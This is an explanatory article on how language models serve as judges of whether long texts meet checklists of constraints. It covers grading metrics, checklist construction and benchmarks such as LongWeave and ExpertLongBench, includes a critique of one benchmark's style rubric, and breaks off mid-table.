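# Language models as judges of whether long texts meet their constraints

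## Language models as graders of long text

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. Developers and researchers now often use one model to check whether another model's output meets a list of requirements. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It costs less than human grading and can assess free prose, which older automatic measures handle badly. But the grading model also makes mistakes, and long texts create more opportunities for them.

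*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for long-form writing. In one task, a model receives a table of 200 transactions and has to write a sales report of about 1,000 words that answers 20 questions, including who sold the most, what the average deal was worth and how many sales representatives met their targets. In the paper's worked example, the report gives the number of representatives who met their targets as 6 of 20, when the correct number is 10.

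One old way to grade such a report is to count the words it shares with a correct answer. This method can score a false sentence above a true one. If the correct answer is "Ten of the 20 reps met their targets", the false sentence "Six of the 20 reps met their targets" contains seven of its eight words, while the true sentence "Half the sales staff hit quota" contains only "the".

A simple program can calculate the right number from the table, but it then has to find the report's number in 1,000 words of prose. If it searches for "10", it misses "ten" and "half", and it may match "the top 10 products" instead. A programmer could add those variants, but would need different ones for the next question. A language model can read the sentence about half the sales staff, work out that half of 20 is 10, and accept it. Researchers have to measure how reliably it does so.

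### Terms

A judge is a language model that checks whether a text meets its constraints. A constraint is one requirement for the text, such as a style rule, a fact to include or a question to answer. Someone has to phrase each constraint as an item, which is a single statement or question that the judge can check, such as "Does the report give the number of representatives who met their targets?" The judge's decision on an item is a verdict, usually yes or no and sometimes partial. The items for one text make up its checklist.

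Judges often get a reference answer or a rubric to help them decide. A reference answer is a known correct answer or text, here "10 of 20", that the judge compares with what it reads. A rubric is a set of written criteria, often with examples or weights. For the sales report, a rubric might specify that a rounded figure still counts as correct.

A reference answer can greatly reduce a language model's grading errors. In an early test, reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each in two orders. With a plain prompt, it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem on its own and then saw that solution as a reference, it made this error in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong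 answers it was grading misled it. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges with rubrics, with references, with both and with neither, and concluded that these aids help on long documents but are not always sufficient.

### Scoring, comparing and ranking

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one text and gives it a score or a verdict. In pairwise judging, it sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks several texts.

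Checking constraints requires pointwise grading, in which a judge assesses each text on its own. Preferring report A to report B doesn't show whether either has the right number of representatives. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, also distinguishes comparison from grading by rubric, which requires absolute judgments about a single solution, including its missing steps and any partial credit.

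Pointwise judging also scales better than pairwise judging, which takes 45 comparisons to cover every pair among 10 reports and 4,950 among 100. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that a judge scoring one answer at a time may miss slight differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. Much of the early evidence about judges comes from pairwise tests, so applying it to checklists requires some care.

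### From word overlap to judges

For two decades, researchers graded text by its overlap with a reference text. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the words and phrases that the two texts share. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

These measures work poorly when many different answers are acceptable. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reported that ROUGE-L could not separate valid from invalid long answers, because trivial answers scored almost as high as strong ones. *All for law and law for all* (2025), which describes a legal research system, dropped ROUGE recall because correct answers worded differently from the reference scored low, while longer answers gained credit for containing more of the reference's phrases.

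*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares overlap measures with language models as judges. Seven models answered questions from three datasets, people rated the answers, and the researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between each automatic measure and the human ratings. The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the seven answering models.

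| Dataset and type of question | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge, detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ambiguous factual questions | −0.02 to 0.53 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| ANTIQUE, open-ended questions | −0.14 to 0.29 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| WikiEval, closed factual questions | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.60 |

Overlap was competitive with the judge only on WikiEval, where each question has a narrow answer. It did somewhat better than the judge there, but was close to useless on open-ended questions. The sales report falls between these cases because its questions are closed but its prose is free-form.

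Language models became popular as judges with the MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues in June 2023. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions. Six models answered them, and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4's preferences matched the experts' in 85% of votes, while the experts matched one another in 81%. Many later users of judges relied on this result, but it excludes ties, and the researchers also counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4's preference changed when the two answers swapped places. These exclusions left 859 of the 1,343 votes on the first-part questions. With all the votes included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time.

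In November 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that doesn't use a language model as a judge. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words" or "refrain from the use of any commas". It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear.

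The programs made mistakes even within these limits. If a prompt required an email to end with a certain postscript and the model put the postscript in bold, a plain text search failed the email because the formatting asterisks broke the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser count, which repeats the check after removing asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. Under this count, the share of prompts that GPT-4 fully obeyed rose from 76.9% to 79.3%. The looser count can also wrongly pass a text, such as one that exceeds a word limit only when its first line is included.

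Later benchmarks added constraints that a program can't check. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) cites CFBench, a collection of Chinese tasks that relies mainly on judges with checklists. Other researchers trained models specifically to judge, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, all from 2023 and listed in *FairJudge* (2026). Much stronger models have since replaced the GPT-4 of 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of a judge in late 2026.

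### How to measure a judge

Meta-evaluation tests a judge by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are the verdicts that human annotators or a program have set as correct. The obvious measure, the share of verdicts that match, can make a judge look better than it is because some matches happen by chance. In the MT-Bench votes, two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time when ties are excluded and 33% when they are included. The measure can be even more misleading on a checklist, where most items may have the same gold label, because a judge that always gave that label would match most of them.

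For example, a report might have 20 constraints, of which it violates 5 and meets 15 according to the gold labels. The judge flags 4 violations, of which 3 are real. It has raised one false alarm and missed two violations, so it agrees with the gold labels on 17 of the 20 constraints, or 85%.

Precision is the share of flagged violations that are real, which in this example is 3 of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flagged, which is 3 of 5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67, so it stays low if either one is low.

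The same calculation applies to the constraints that the text meets. The judge marked 16 constraints as met, and 14 of them were, which gives a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.78, so the rare class has the same weight as the common one.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The judge flags 20% of items and the gold labels flag 25%, so if the two were unrelated, they would both flag an item 5% of the time (0.20 × 0.25) and both pass it 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75). Chance agreement is therefore 65%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

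The value of these measures is plain from a judge that passes everything without reading it.

| | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85% | 75% |
| F1 on violations | 0.67 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0 |

Rankings need a different measure, such as Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of texts the judge puts in the same order as the gold ranking. Suppose the gold order of four reports is A, B, C, D and the judge's is A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, five agree and one (B and C) disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Chen and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties. If the judge had tied B and C, five pairs would agree and none would disagree, so tau-b would be 5 ÷ √(6 × 5) = 0.91.

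### Three kinds of check

Constraints on a long text can concern its style, its content or the answers it gives, and the judge must check for something different in each case.

To check a text against a style rule, a judge looks for breaches. Under the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newspapers follow, writers spell out the numbers one to nine, so "7 apples" should be "seven apples". A breach can occur in any sentence, so the judge must read them all before passing the text.

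A text that must include certain content meets the constraint if it mentions that content clearly once, anywhere. For example, a biography might have to say that its subject took part in a certain event in 1821. Such facts may come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object.

When a text has to answer a question, the judge needs to decide both whether it addresses the question and whether its answer is right. The report with 6 of 20 representatives addresses its question but gets the answer wrong. A judge can often tell from the text alone whether the question is addressed, but it needs the reference answer or the table to tell whether the answer is right.

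### What length adds

Most early tests of judges used answers of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chen and colleagues point out that with a longer document, the judge also has to assess organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage of several subtopics. For example, a sales report might give a figure as 10 of 20 representatives in its opening summary and as 6 of 20 four paragraphs later, and a judge that stops at the first mention will pass the report despite the inconsistency.

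Sometimes one constraint applies in many places. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asked models for texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a floor-by-floor design for a 100-storey tower. One instruction puts an aerial gym on the 34th floor. Another calls for a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th upwards, which makes nine places to check. The researchers split each text into floors and checked the relevant ones separately. This works because the floors are numbered. An ordinary report has no such markers, so the judge has to find the relevant passages before assessing them.

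Models find omissions even harder to detect. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models given both the original and the edited version found insertions with an F1 of 86.2 to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but scored on average 56.9% lower on omissions. Models did worse when less text was missing.

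Models probably miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which they weigh the parts of their input against one another, has nothing to act on where text is missing. Consistent with this, *AbsenceBench* found that models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) describes the same weakness in judges of clinical notes. It also cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors, so the weakness may be particular to machine judges.

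The clinical study suggests that checking facts one at a time can get around the problem. In one of its examples, a judge that graded each note as a whole passed every version, while a procedure that checked each fact separately found one missing, and a physician working blind agreed. A checklist specifies what to check, so the judge doesn't have to identify omissions unaided, but this helps only with facts that someone has put on the list.

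## Turning requirements into a list of items to check

Researchers often split the question of whether a text meets its requirements into many small ones, each with a yes or no answer. The answer to a single broad question, such as "Does this sales report do what the client asked?", is hard to use because it doesn't show which requirement failed, and two judges may weigh the same faults differently.

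In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how much a list of requirements helps human graders agree. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then with a list of yes/no questions. For each pair of models, the researchers worked out which response each expert's grades favoured. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders), was 0.284 with the single score and 0.532 with the list. The experts always gave the single score first, so some of the improvement may come from reading the responses a second time.

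Experts can write the list of items to check, or a language model can derive it from the instruction or the finished text. A program can also generate a task and its correct answers together, so no one has to derive the list afterward.

### Lists written by experts

Professional documents often have requirements that the client never states. A lawyer who asks for a case summary expects it to give the cause of action, the statute or constitutional provision behind the claim, and the remedy sought. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) lists requirements like these for 11 tasks in 9 domains, including law, medicine, chemistry and finance, with outputs that can exceed 5,000 tokens. Experts designed the lists for six of the tasks, and for the other five the researchers refined and expanded established evaluation protocols. The list for legal case summaries alone took more than 10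 hours of expert effort.

Each of the 1,050 samples comes with a reference text by a human author. The grading procedure, CLEAR, compares a model's text with this reference one item at a time:

1. Experts fix the list for the task. A legal case summary has 26 items.
2. GPT-4o reads the reference and extracts everything relevant to each item, or enters "N/A" if it finds nothing.
3. Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper model that anyone can download, does the same for the text under test.
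4. GPT-4o, now acting as the judge, compares the two extracts for each item. It decides whether the text's extract contains everything in the reference's extract, and whether the reverse is true.
5. The verdicts become scores. Recall is the share of items on which the text contains the reference's information, and precision is the share on which the reference contains the text's information. F1 combines them, and the task score is the average F1 over all samples.

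Suppose the reference says that the plaintiffs sought damages and an injunction. A summary that mentions only the damages has lower recall, while one that adds a third remedy, found in the court papers but not in the reference, has lower precision. CLEAR can therefore penalise a correct detail because the human author left it out.

The judge in CLEAR compares only short extracts, which avoids much of the difficulty of long documents. But if the extracting model overlooks a passage, the judge will treat the information as missing. Ruan and colleagues checked GPT-4o's extracts from the references on two tasks and found them more than 90% faithful and complete. Qwen's extracts matched GPT-4o's with an average F1 of 90.1% on four tasks. On the same tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely as judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.89. The last two checks compare models with each other,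 so they can't reveal mistakes that the models share.

The table shows five of the tasks and, for each, the best F1 among the first 11 models. A statement of facts is the part of a legal brief that sets out what happened, and ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.

| Task | Items | Average input, tokens | Average reference, tokens | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal statement of facts | 41 | 187,302 | 5,155 | 7.9 |
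| Legal case summary | 26 | 113,745 | 1,778 | 16.5 |
| Clinical note | 29 | 1,304 | 479 | 26.1 |
| Company ESG report | 27 | 69,297 | 280 | 50.8 |
| Protein description | 5 | 111 | 274 | 10.3 |

In an earlier version of *ExpertLongBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average F1 over all 11 tasks, at 26.8. The updated version covers 15 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 33.4. Length explains only part of the difficulty, since models scored almost as badly on short protein descriptions as on the longest legal documents. Only the two legal tasks have references that average more than 500 tokens.

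The models' texts covered more than 67% of the required items, but much of the content was wrong. In the ESG task, models that covered more items tended to score lower. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the structure of the source reports shows a model which headings to fill, but the volume of information makes it hard to pick out what matters to stakeholders. Many of these texts would have scored highly on a checklist that only tested whether they mentioned each subject.

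Newer benchmarks still involve experts. *AnalystBench* (Pham, Wang and colleagues) uses expert-validated checklists for 20 real report-writing tasks. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), professionals judged more than 7,000 pairs of a response and a criterion. The best models still failed many of these criteria, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 65.9% overall.

### Lists taken from the instruction

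When an instruction spells out its requirements, the list can restate them. In an early example, Qin and colleagues split 500 instructions by hand into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the reviews. They split this instruction into eight questions. One of these, "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?", must be answered no if even one review has two sentences.

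One expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second checked them until both agreed that every question was clear and tested only one thing. The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = Σ rᵢⱼ ÷ Σ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of questions for instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies question j and 0 otherwise. DRFR is therefore the share of all the questions in the benchmark that the model's responses satisfy. The best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 89.4% when judged by an earlier version of GPT-4. On the 50 instructions that human experts also graded, this judge matched the experts' majority verdicts 89% of the time and cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

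The method has since spread to conversations. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 expert-written prompts covering complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt, where a developer sets standing rules for a chatbot. Each prompt's author also wrote its criteria, so the list is more likely to reflect what the author meant, and reviewers then checked it over several rounds. The lists average between 6 and 10 items, depending on the category. To keep the benchmark difficult, the researchers kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

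The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, decided on each item separately, and a response passed only if it met them all. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the time on average across the three categories, and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. These figures aren't comparable with DRFR, which gives credit for each item met. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the complex single requests from *AdvancedIF* and reports both the share of responses that meet every item and the share of items met.

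Writing lists by hand is too slow for the large collections of prompts that developers use to train models, so He and colleagues also trained a model to generate them, using a small set of lists written by experts. The simplest approach, which *AutoChecklist* (2026) calls direct generation, is to turn the instruction into questions with a single request to a language model. Other methods in its survey produce one list for a whole collection of tasks, starting from reviewers' feedback, quality dimensions that experts define, or sessions in which people and models think aloud while grading.

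A model that turns an instruction into a checklist also has to infer the requirements its writer took for granted. *RubricBench* (2026) prompts the model to list explicit constraints, such as quantities and formats, along with implied ones, such as answering every sub-question. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined the items that brought judges closer to human ratings. About 60% restated something explicit in the question, and about 30% covered something important but implicit.

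In professional work, a model may not know the implicit requirements either, so *JADE* (2026) adds experts' hints for the type of query to the prompt that generates the list. The prompt calls for 4 to 6 items for a simple query and 8 to 15 for a complex one. The first item always checks that the response contains the main thing the user wanted, such as product links or specific data. This costs less than having an expert write every list, but the items still depend on how well the model applies the hints.

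### How items go wrong

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), in which a model generates checklists for training, illustrates good and bad items with a short instruction: write exactly three bullet points about Paris and don't use the word "travel". A good list has three items:

- Does the response contain exactly three bullet points?
- Is each bullet point about Paris?
- Does the response avoid the word "travel"?

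Suppose a response has four bullet points, all about Paris, and avoids the banned word. It meets two of the three items, or 67%. The table shows how a faulty list would change that score. The too-broad item and the question about engagement come from *Soft-SVeRL*, and the other changes are further examples.

| Fault | Change to the list | Score of the same response |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Merge the first two items into "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" | 1 of 2 (50%) |
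| Too fine | Ask separately whether the first, second and third bullet points are about Paris | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Overlapping | Add "Does the response stop after the third bullet point?" | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Wrong | Add "Is the response engaging?" | 2 or 3 of 4 (50% or 75%) |
| Missing | Leave out the number of bullet points | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The response has the same single fault in every case, but its score ranges from 50% to 100%. A broad item doesn't show which requirement failed. Splitting a requirement too finely gives it extra weight, and overlapping items penalise one mistake twice. The question about engagement is unrelated to the instruction, so the score depends on the judge's taste.

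An all-or-nothing rule, like the one in *AdvancedIF*, removes some of these problems. This response would fail with every list except the one that omits the number of bullet points, however finely the list divides the other requirements. But the rule makes wrong items more harmful, because one wrong item can make a response fail even if it follows the instruction perfectly.

Even a careful list can contain items that overlap. In the hotel example from Qin and colleagues, one question is whether there are exactly ten reviews and another is whether five are positive and five negative, so a response with nine reviews fails both.

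In practice, checklists also sometimes include items that a correct response doesn't need to meet. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* describes a task where a model had to identify the programming language of some code. One checklist item was whether the response recognised the syntax of a conditional statement as typical of C-style languages. A response could name the right language without mentioning this. The small judge Qwen2.5-7B agreed less with human graders with the checklist than without one.

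Longer texts make it harder to choose how detailed a checklist should be. Xiao and colleagues note that broad checklists lead to vague claims that a judge can't easily verify, while very detailed ones, meant to cover every special case, complicate the check. *Soft-SVeRL* reports that most of its generated lists have five to eight items. That is probably enough to check a text of three bullet points, but in *LongWeave* the number of questions that a sales report must answer grows with the length of the report.

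### Lists taken from the output

A model can also write the items after reading the text it has to grade. The prompts in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) require items that refer directly to that text. One prompt requires one to six open-ended questions that must not prejudge the text's quality. Items written this way can address a particular phrase in a literary translation, which a list written in advance could not. But the answer to an open-ended question is a description, which the judge still has to turn into a grade.

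Checking facts may require reading the output first, because nobody knows in advance which claims a model will make. Some methods extract each claim from a text and look for evidence in a search engine or a database. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that reports based on retrieved evidence need this check throughout, as well as expert criteria. If a sentence has no citation, its procedure looks for a source in the earlier context. The procedure then combines the checks of individual claims into scores for the whole report.

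A list of claims drawn from the output can't show what the output left out. If a sales report omits how many representatives met their targets, the list will have no item about it for the judge to check. A report that correctly answers 10 of its 20 questions and skips the rest could pass every item. The judge therefore still needs a list of required content, which claims from the output can only supplement.

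### Building a task around known answers

Experts, instructions and outputs are all sources of items for an existing task. In *LongWeave*, Xiao and colleagues instead decide first what a correct text must contain, then build a task that requires it. They call this Constraint-Verifier Evaluation, or Target-Anchored Evaluation in the conference abstract. A verifier is the correct answer or statement that the output is later compared with, so it serves as a reference answer for one item.

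The first step generates the source material X, the constraints C and the verifiers V together:

(X, C, V) ← f(θ), where θ ~ Θ

Θ is the set of possible settings for a task, θ is one random draw from it, and f is a script that follows fixed rules. For a sales report, the settings include the region, the period, the sales target and the names of the representatives. The script also draws some tendencies at random, such as shrinking sales or one representative who does unusually badly, and generates a table of transactions that reflects them. It then calculates results from the table and pairs each with a question. The table is X, the questions are C and the calculated results are the answers, V.

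The model under test, L, receives the material, the task instruction I and the constraints, and writes the output O:

O = L(X, I, C)

It never sees the verifiers. In the last step, a scoring function compares the output with them:

S = Score(O, V)

Each constraint has exactly one verifier. In a biography, the constraint is a triple containing a fact that the model has to include, and the verifier is a sentence that states the same fact. In a news article, the constraint is a statement that breaks a style rule, such as "The event is on July 3rd", and the verifier is the corrected version that the model has to write, "The event is on July 3".

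*LongWeave* has seven tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | Repair style violations in Python code and keep it runnable | Programs and a judge |
| Biography | Turn triples from a knowledge graph into a life story | Judge |
| Sales report | Answer set questions from a table of transactions | Judge |
| News writing | Write an article in Associated Press style that includes given statements | Judge |
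| Dictionary | Put a given entry at a given position in a long list of entries | Program |
| State machine | Follow a table of rules step by step and record each step | Program |
| Paragraph reordering | Restore the order of shuffled paragraphs | Program |

In most tasks, scripts generate everything. The exceptions are news writing, for which GPT-4o produced the topics and statements, and paragraph reordering, which uses existing documents. Qwen2.5-72B is the main judge. When a task has several measures, its score is their harmonic mean.

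Each task comes in four versions, with target lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. With 200 samples per version, each model produced 5,600 texts. Of the 23 models Xiao and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score, 54.56 out of 100. The table gives its results and those of three other well-known models.

| Model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
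| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.86 | 59.25 | 52.85 | 42.28 | 54.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.44 | 56.17 | 49.20 | 35.75 | 50.39 |
| o3-mini | 62.06 | 56.12 | 43.04 | 30.66 | 47.97 |
| GPT-4o | 56.18 | 50.30 | 37.65 | 25.03 | 42.29 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores don't indicate what models can do in late 2026. The differences between tasks may be more informative. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.16 on biographies, where it only had to include the facts it received, but 24.62 on sales reports, where it had to calculate the answers. No model scored above 35.67 on sales reports.

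Scores fall with length for more than one reason. Longer versions contain more facts, questions or errors to fix, so the model has more to get right as well as more to write. Many models also stopped early. When the target was 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o's outputs averaged about 950 and DeepSeek-R1's about 1,560, and no model averaged half the target. The last column of scores therefore shows how models handled requests for 8,000 tokens, but is weak evidence of the quality of texts that long.

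### Checkability and realism

A generated task comes with its answers, so nobody has to label the samples or spend 10 hours writing a list. The researchers can produce as many samples as they need and adjust the difficulty. When a judge marks the number of representatives as wrong, they can check its verdict against the number a script calculated.

Even when the answers are known, though, not every verdict is reliable. Xiao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judge Llama 3.1 8B on 100 samples. Their scores for biographies were almost the same, between 59.86 and 60.66, but their scores for news writing ranged from 10.40 to 28.88. Judging a biography only requires finding stated facts, while judging news writing also requires applying rules of style, some of which are vague, such as "Avoid long or complex sentences."

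The list can also contain errors. Under the style guide for the news task, writers should capitalise the first word after a colon only if it begins a complete sentence or is a proper noun. The guide's example of correct usage, "The following: Rules.", breaks this rule. An expert editor would probably have noticed the mistake.

The loss of realism is easy to see in one of the biographies. The subject, an ambassador, took part in an event in 1821 and wrote a manifesto published in 1874. The required facts also include the birth years of two other people, 1961 and 1979, and that one of them is a retail merchandiser. The generator has rules to keep dates plausible, but they evidently didn't prevent this combination. A good biographer would lose points for leaving out the merchandiser or questioning the dates.

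Generated tasks also make choosing what to include easier than it is in practice. The model receives the exact questions its sales report must answer, whereas a real analyst often has to decide which figures matter. This kind of selection was difficult for models in Ruan and colleagues' ESG task, and a script can't easily produce a correct answer for it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that *LongWeave* focuses on factual accuracy and structure and covers little creative writing.

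Generated tasks therefore work best for comparing models, or testing judges, on skills with calculable answers. They don't help a company that wants to grade a report on its own sales, because no script created the data and the list together. The company could still calculate some answers from its records, but an expert, or a model with an expert's guidance, would have to decide which questions the report should answer.

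## Checking style rules

To check a style rule on a checklist, a judge has to find the relevant passage, work out what the rule requires there and decide whether the passage complies. In the news-writing task that Xiao and colleagues built for *LongWeave*, the judge gets a corrected version of every sentence it has to check, but its verdicts still depend heavily on how well the rules are written.

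### The news-writing task

The task condenses Associated Press style into ten categories: number usage, punctuation, dates and times, addresses and locations, titles and positions, media references, capitalisation, technical terms, clarity and brevity, and overall consistency. Each category has a few rules, with examples of incorrect and correct usage. Under dates and times, for instance, "8:00 p.m." should be "8 p.m."

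For each news topic, GPT-4o wrote the rule-breaking statements, corrected them, and explained why each original is wrong. The model under test receives the topic, the rules, the examples and the faulty statements, but not the corrections or explanations. It must write an article that includes every statement in corrected form.

The paper's worked example is an article about the fictional nation of Aurora, which has planted genetically modified trees that glow at night. The article should be about 1,024 words long and cover five subjects, from the science behind the trees to whether the project is progress or hubris. It must also include 20 statements, ten under clarity and brevity and ten under punctuation.

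### What the judge receives and returns

The judge checks the statements one category at a time. Its prompt contains:

- the whole article
- the category's rules, with the incorrect and correct examples
- each statement in its faulty form
- the reason the statement is faulty
- the corrected version

For each statement, the judge first copies the matching passage from the article, or leaves the space empty if it finds none. It then writes its reasoning and gives one verdict on whether the article contains the statement, verbatim or paraphrased, and another on whether the passage follows the rules. The copied passage makes the verdicts easier to audit because a person can find it in the article and check whether the judge chose the right sentence.

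In one of the punctuation statements, scientists have taken proteins "from deep-sea organisms, these proteins allow trees to glow softly at night". This is a comma splice, two complete sentences joined with only a comma. The table shows the correct verdicts for four ways of handling the splice.

| What the article does | Present | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the proteins | No | Not applicable |
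| Copies the statement unchanged | Yes | No |
| Puts a full stop after "organisms" and starts a new sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Says "Proteins from sea creatures make the trees glow" | Yes | Yes |

The sample article in the paper copies the statement word for word, so it includes the fact but does not comply with the style rule. A check for content alone would have given it full credit. Two verdicts show that the model included the fact but failed to edit the statement.

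The judge checks only the required statements, so the checklist wouldn't cover a mistake the model made in a sentence of its own, such as "7 apples". The judge doesn't have to search the whole article for every possible breach, but the score measures only how well the model corrected the planted errors, and the rest of the article could contain many others.

Even a required statement can break a style rule without the judge counting it as an error. The sample article also copies a sentence about the project's three aims, which has a comma before the final "and". The punctuation rules forbid this "Oxford comma", but the judge doesn't count it because the sentence belongs to the clarity category and is checked against different rules.

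### Faults in the rubric

The punctuation category has four rules. Periods and commas go inside quotation marks, lists don't take an Oxford comma, one space follows a period, and the first word after a colon takes a capital only in certain cases. Five of the ten punctuation statements contain a comma splice, which none of these rules covers, and only two contain an Oxford comma.

The judge's instructions are to decide by the listed rules, but each statement comes with a reason and a correction that presumably point to the splice. A judge that applies the rules literally, as instructed, will pass the sample article's sentence. One that relies on the reason will fail it, and most editors would agree.

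Two of the ten punctuation statements have no visible error. One reads, "Does this bold experiment represent progress or hubris? The answer remains unclear." The other describes the launch of the forest project, and the sample article opens with an exact copy of it. The judge receives a reason why that opening sentence is wrong, and if it accepts the reason over its own reading, it will mark a correct sentence as wrong.

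A judge of news style may well accept a mistaken reason. *LongWeave* didn't test this, but *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examined a similar conflict, in which judges had to decide whether a cited document was still in force. With a correct record of replaced documents, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. When a label warned that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to their text-only results, including the false alarms. The comparison is imperfect, because a missing record entry and a false explanation are different kinds of error.

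The colon example breaks the rule it illustrates, which can cause both wrong passes and wrong failures. The rule supports "The following: rules." but the examples support "The following: Rules.", so a judge can justify passing or failing either version. Two judges could therefore disagree without either misreading the instructions.

The rule "Avoid long or complex sentences" causes a different problem, because the rubric doesn't define "long". The ten clarity statements in the example range from 21 to 30 words, counting hyphenated words as one. All ten would fail a 20-word limit, six would fail a 25-word limit, and none would fail a 30-word limit. The corrected versions give the judge examples of acceptable sentences, but they don't show how much longer a sentence could be before it failed.

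Some rules also conflict. Under number usage, writers spell out the numbers one to nine but always use numerals for ages, so "seven children, the youngest of them 8 years old" is correct. The consistency category lists mixing "seven" and "8" as an example of an error, so a judge checking this sentence for consistency could fail it for following the number usage rule.

The rules can also go out of date. Xiao and colleagues cite the 1998 edition of the Stylebook, and their rubric requires "Nashville, Tenn." instead of "Nashville, Tennessee". The Associated Press has spelled out state names in the body of its stories since 2014, so an article in current style would fail that requirement.

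Repetition among the statements also makes the verdicts less certain. One clarity statement and one punctuation statement both report that air quality and tourism improved while wildlife declined. A good writer would give this information once, and the judge might then match that passage to both statements or mark one of them as missing. If the article included the information twice, once corrected and once with its original comma splice, the verdict would depend on which passage the judge copied out.

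These faults make the scores for news writing hard to interpret. No model scored above 31.76 out of 100, and the top scorer, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the judge. Some of the low scores must come from models copying errors, as happened in the sample article, but some may come from the rubric. Xiao and colleagues checked the judge by substituting other models, which gave very different news scores. They did not compare its verdicts with human labels.

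### Which rules need a judge

A program can check some style rules exactly. Other rules depend on what a sentence means, and a few depend on the reader's taste. The news task includes rules of all three kinds.

| How to check the rule | Examples from the news task |
|---|---|
| With a program | No "3rd" in dates; no ":00" in times; no "Mr." or "Mrs."; "email" and not "E-mail"; one space after a period |
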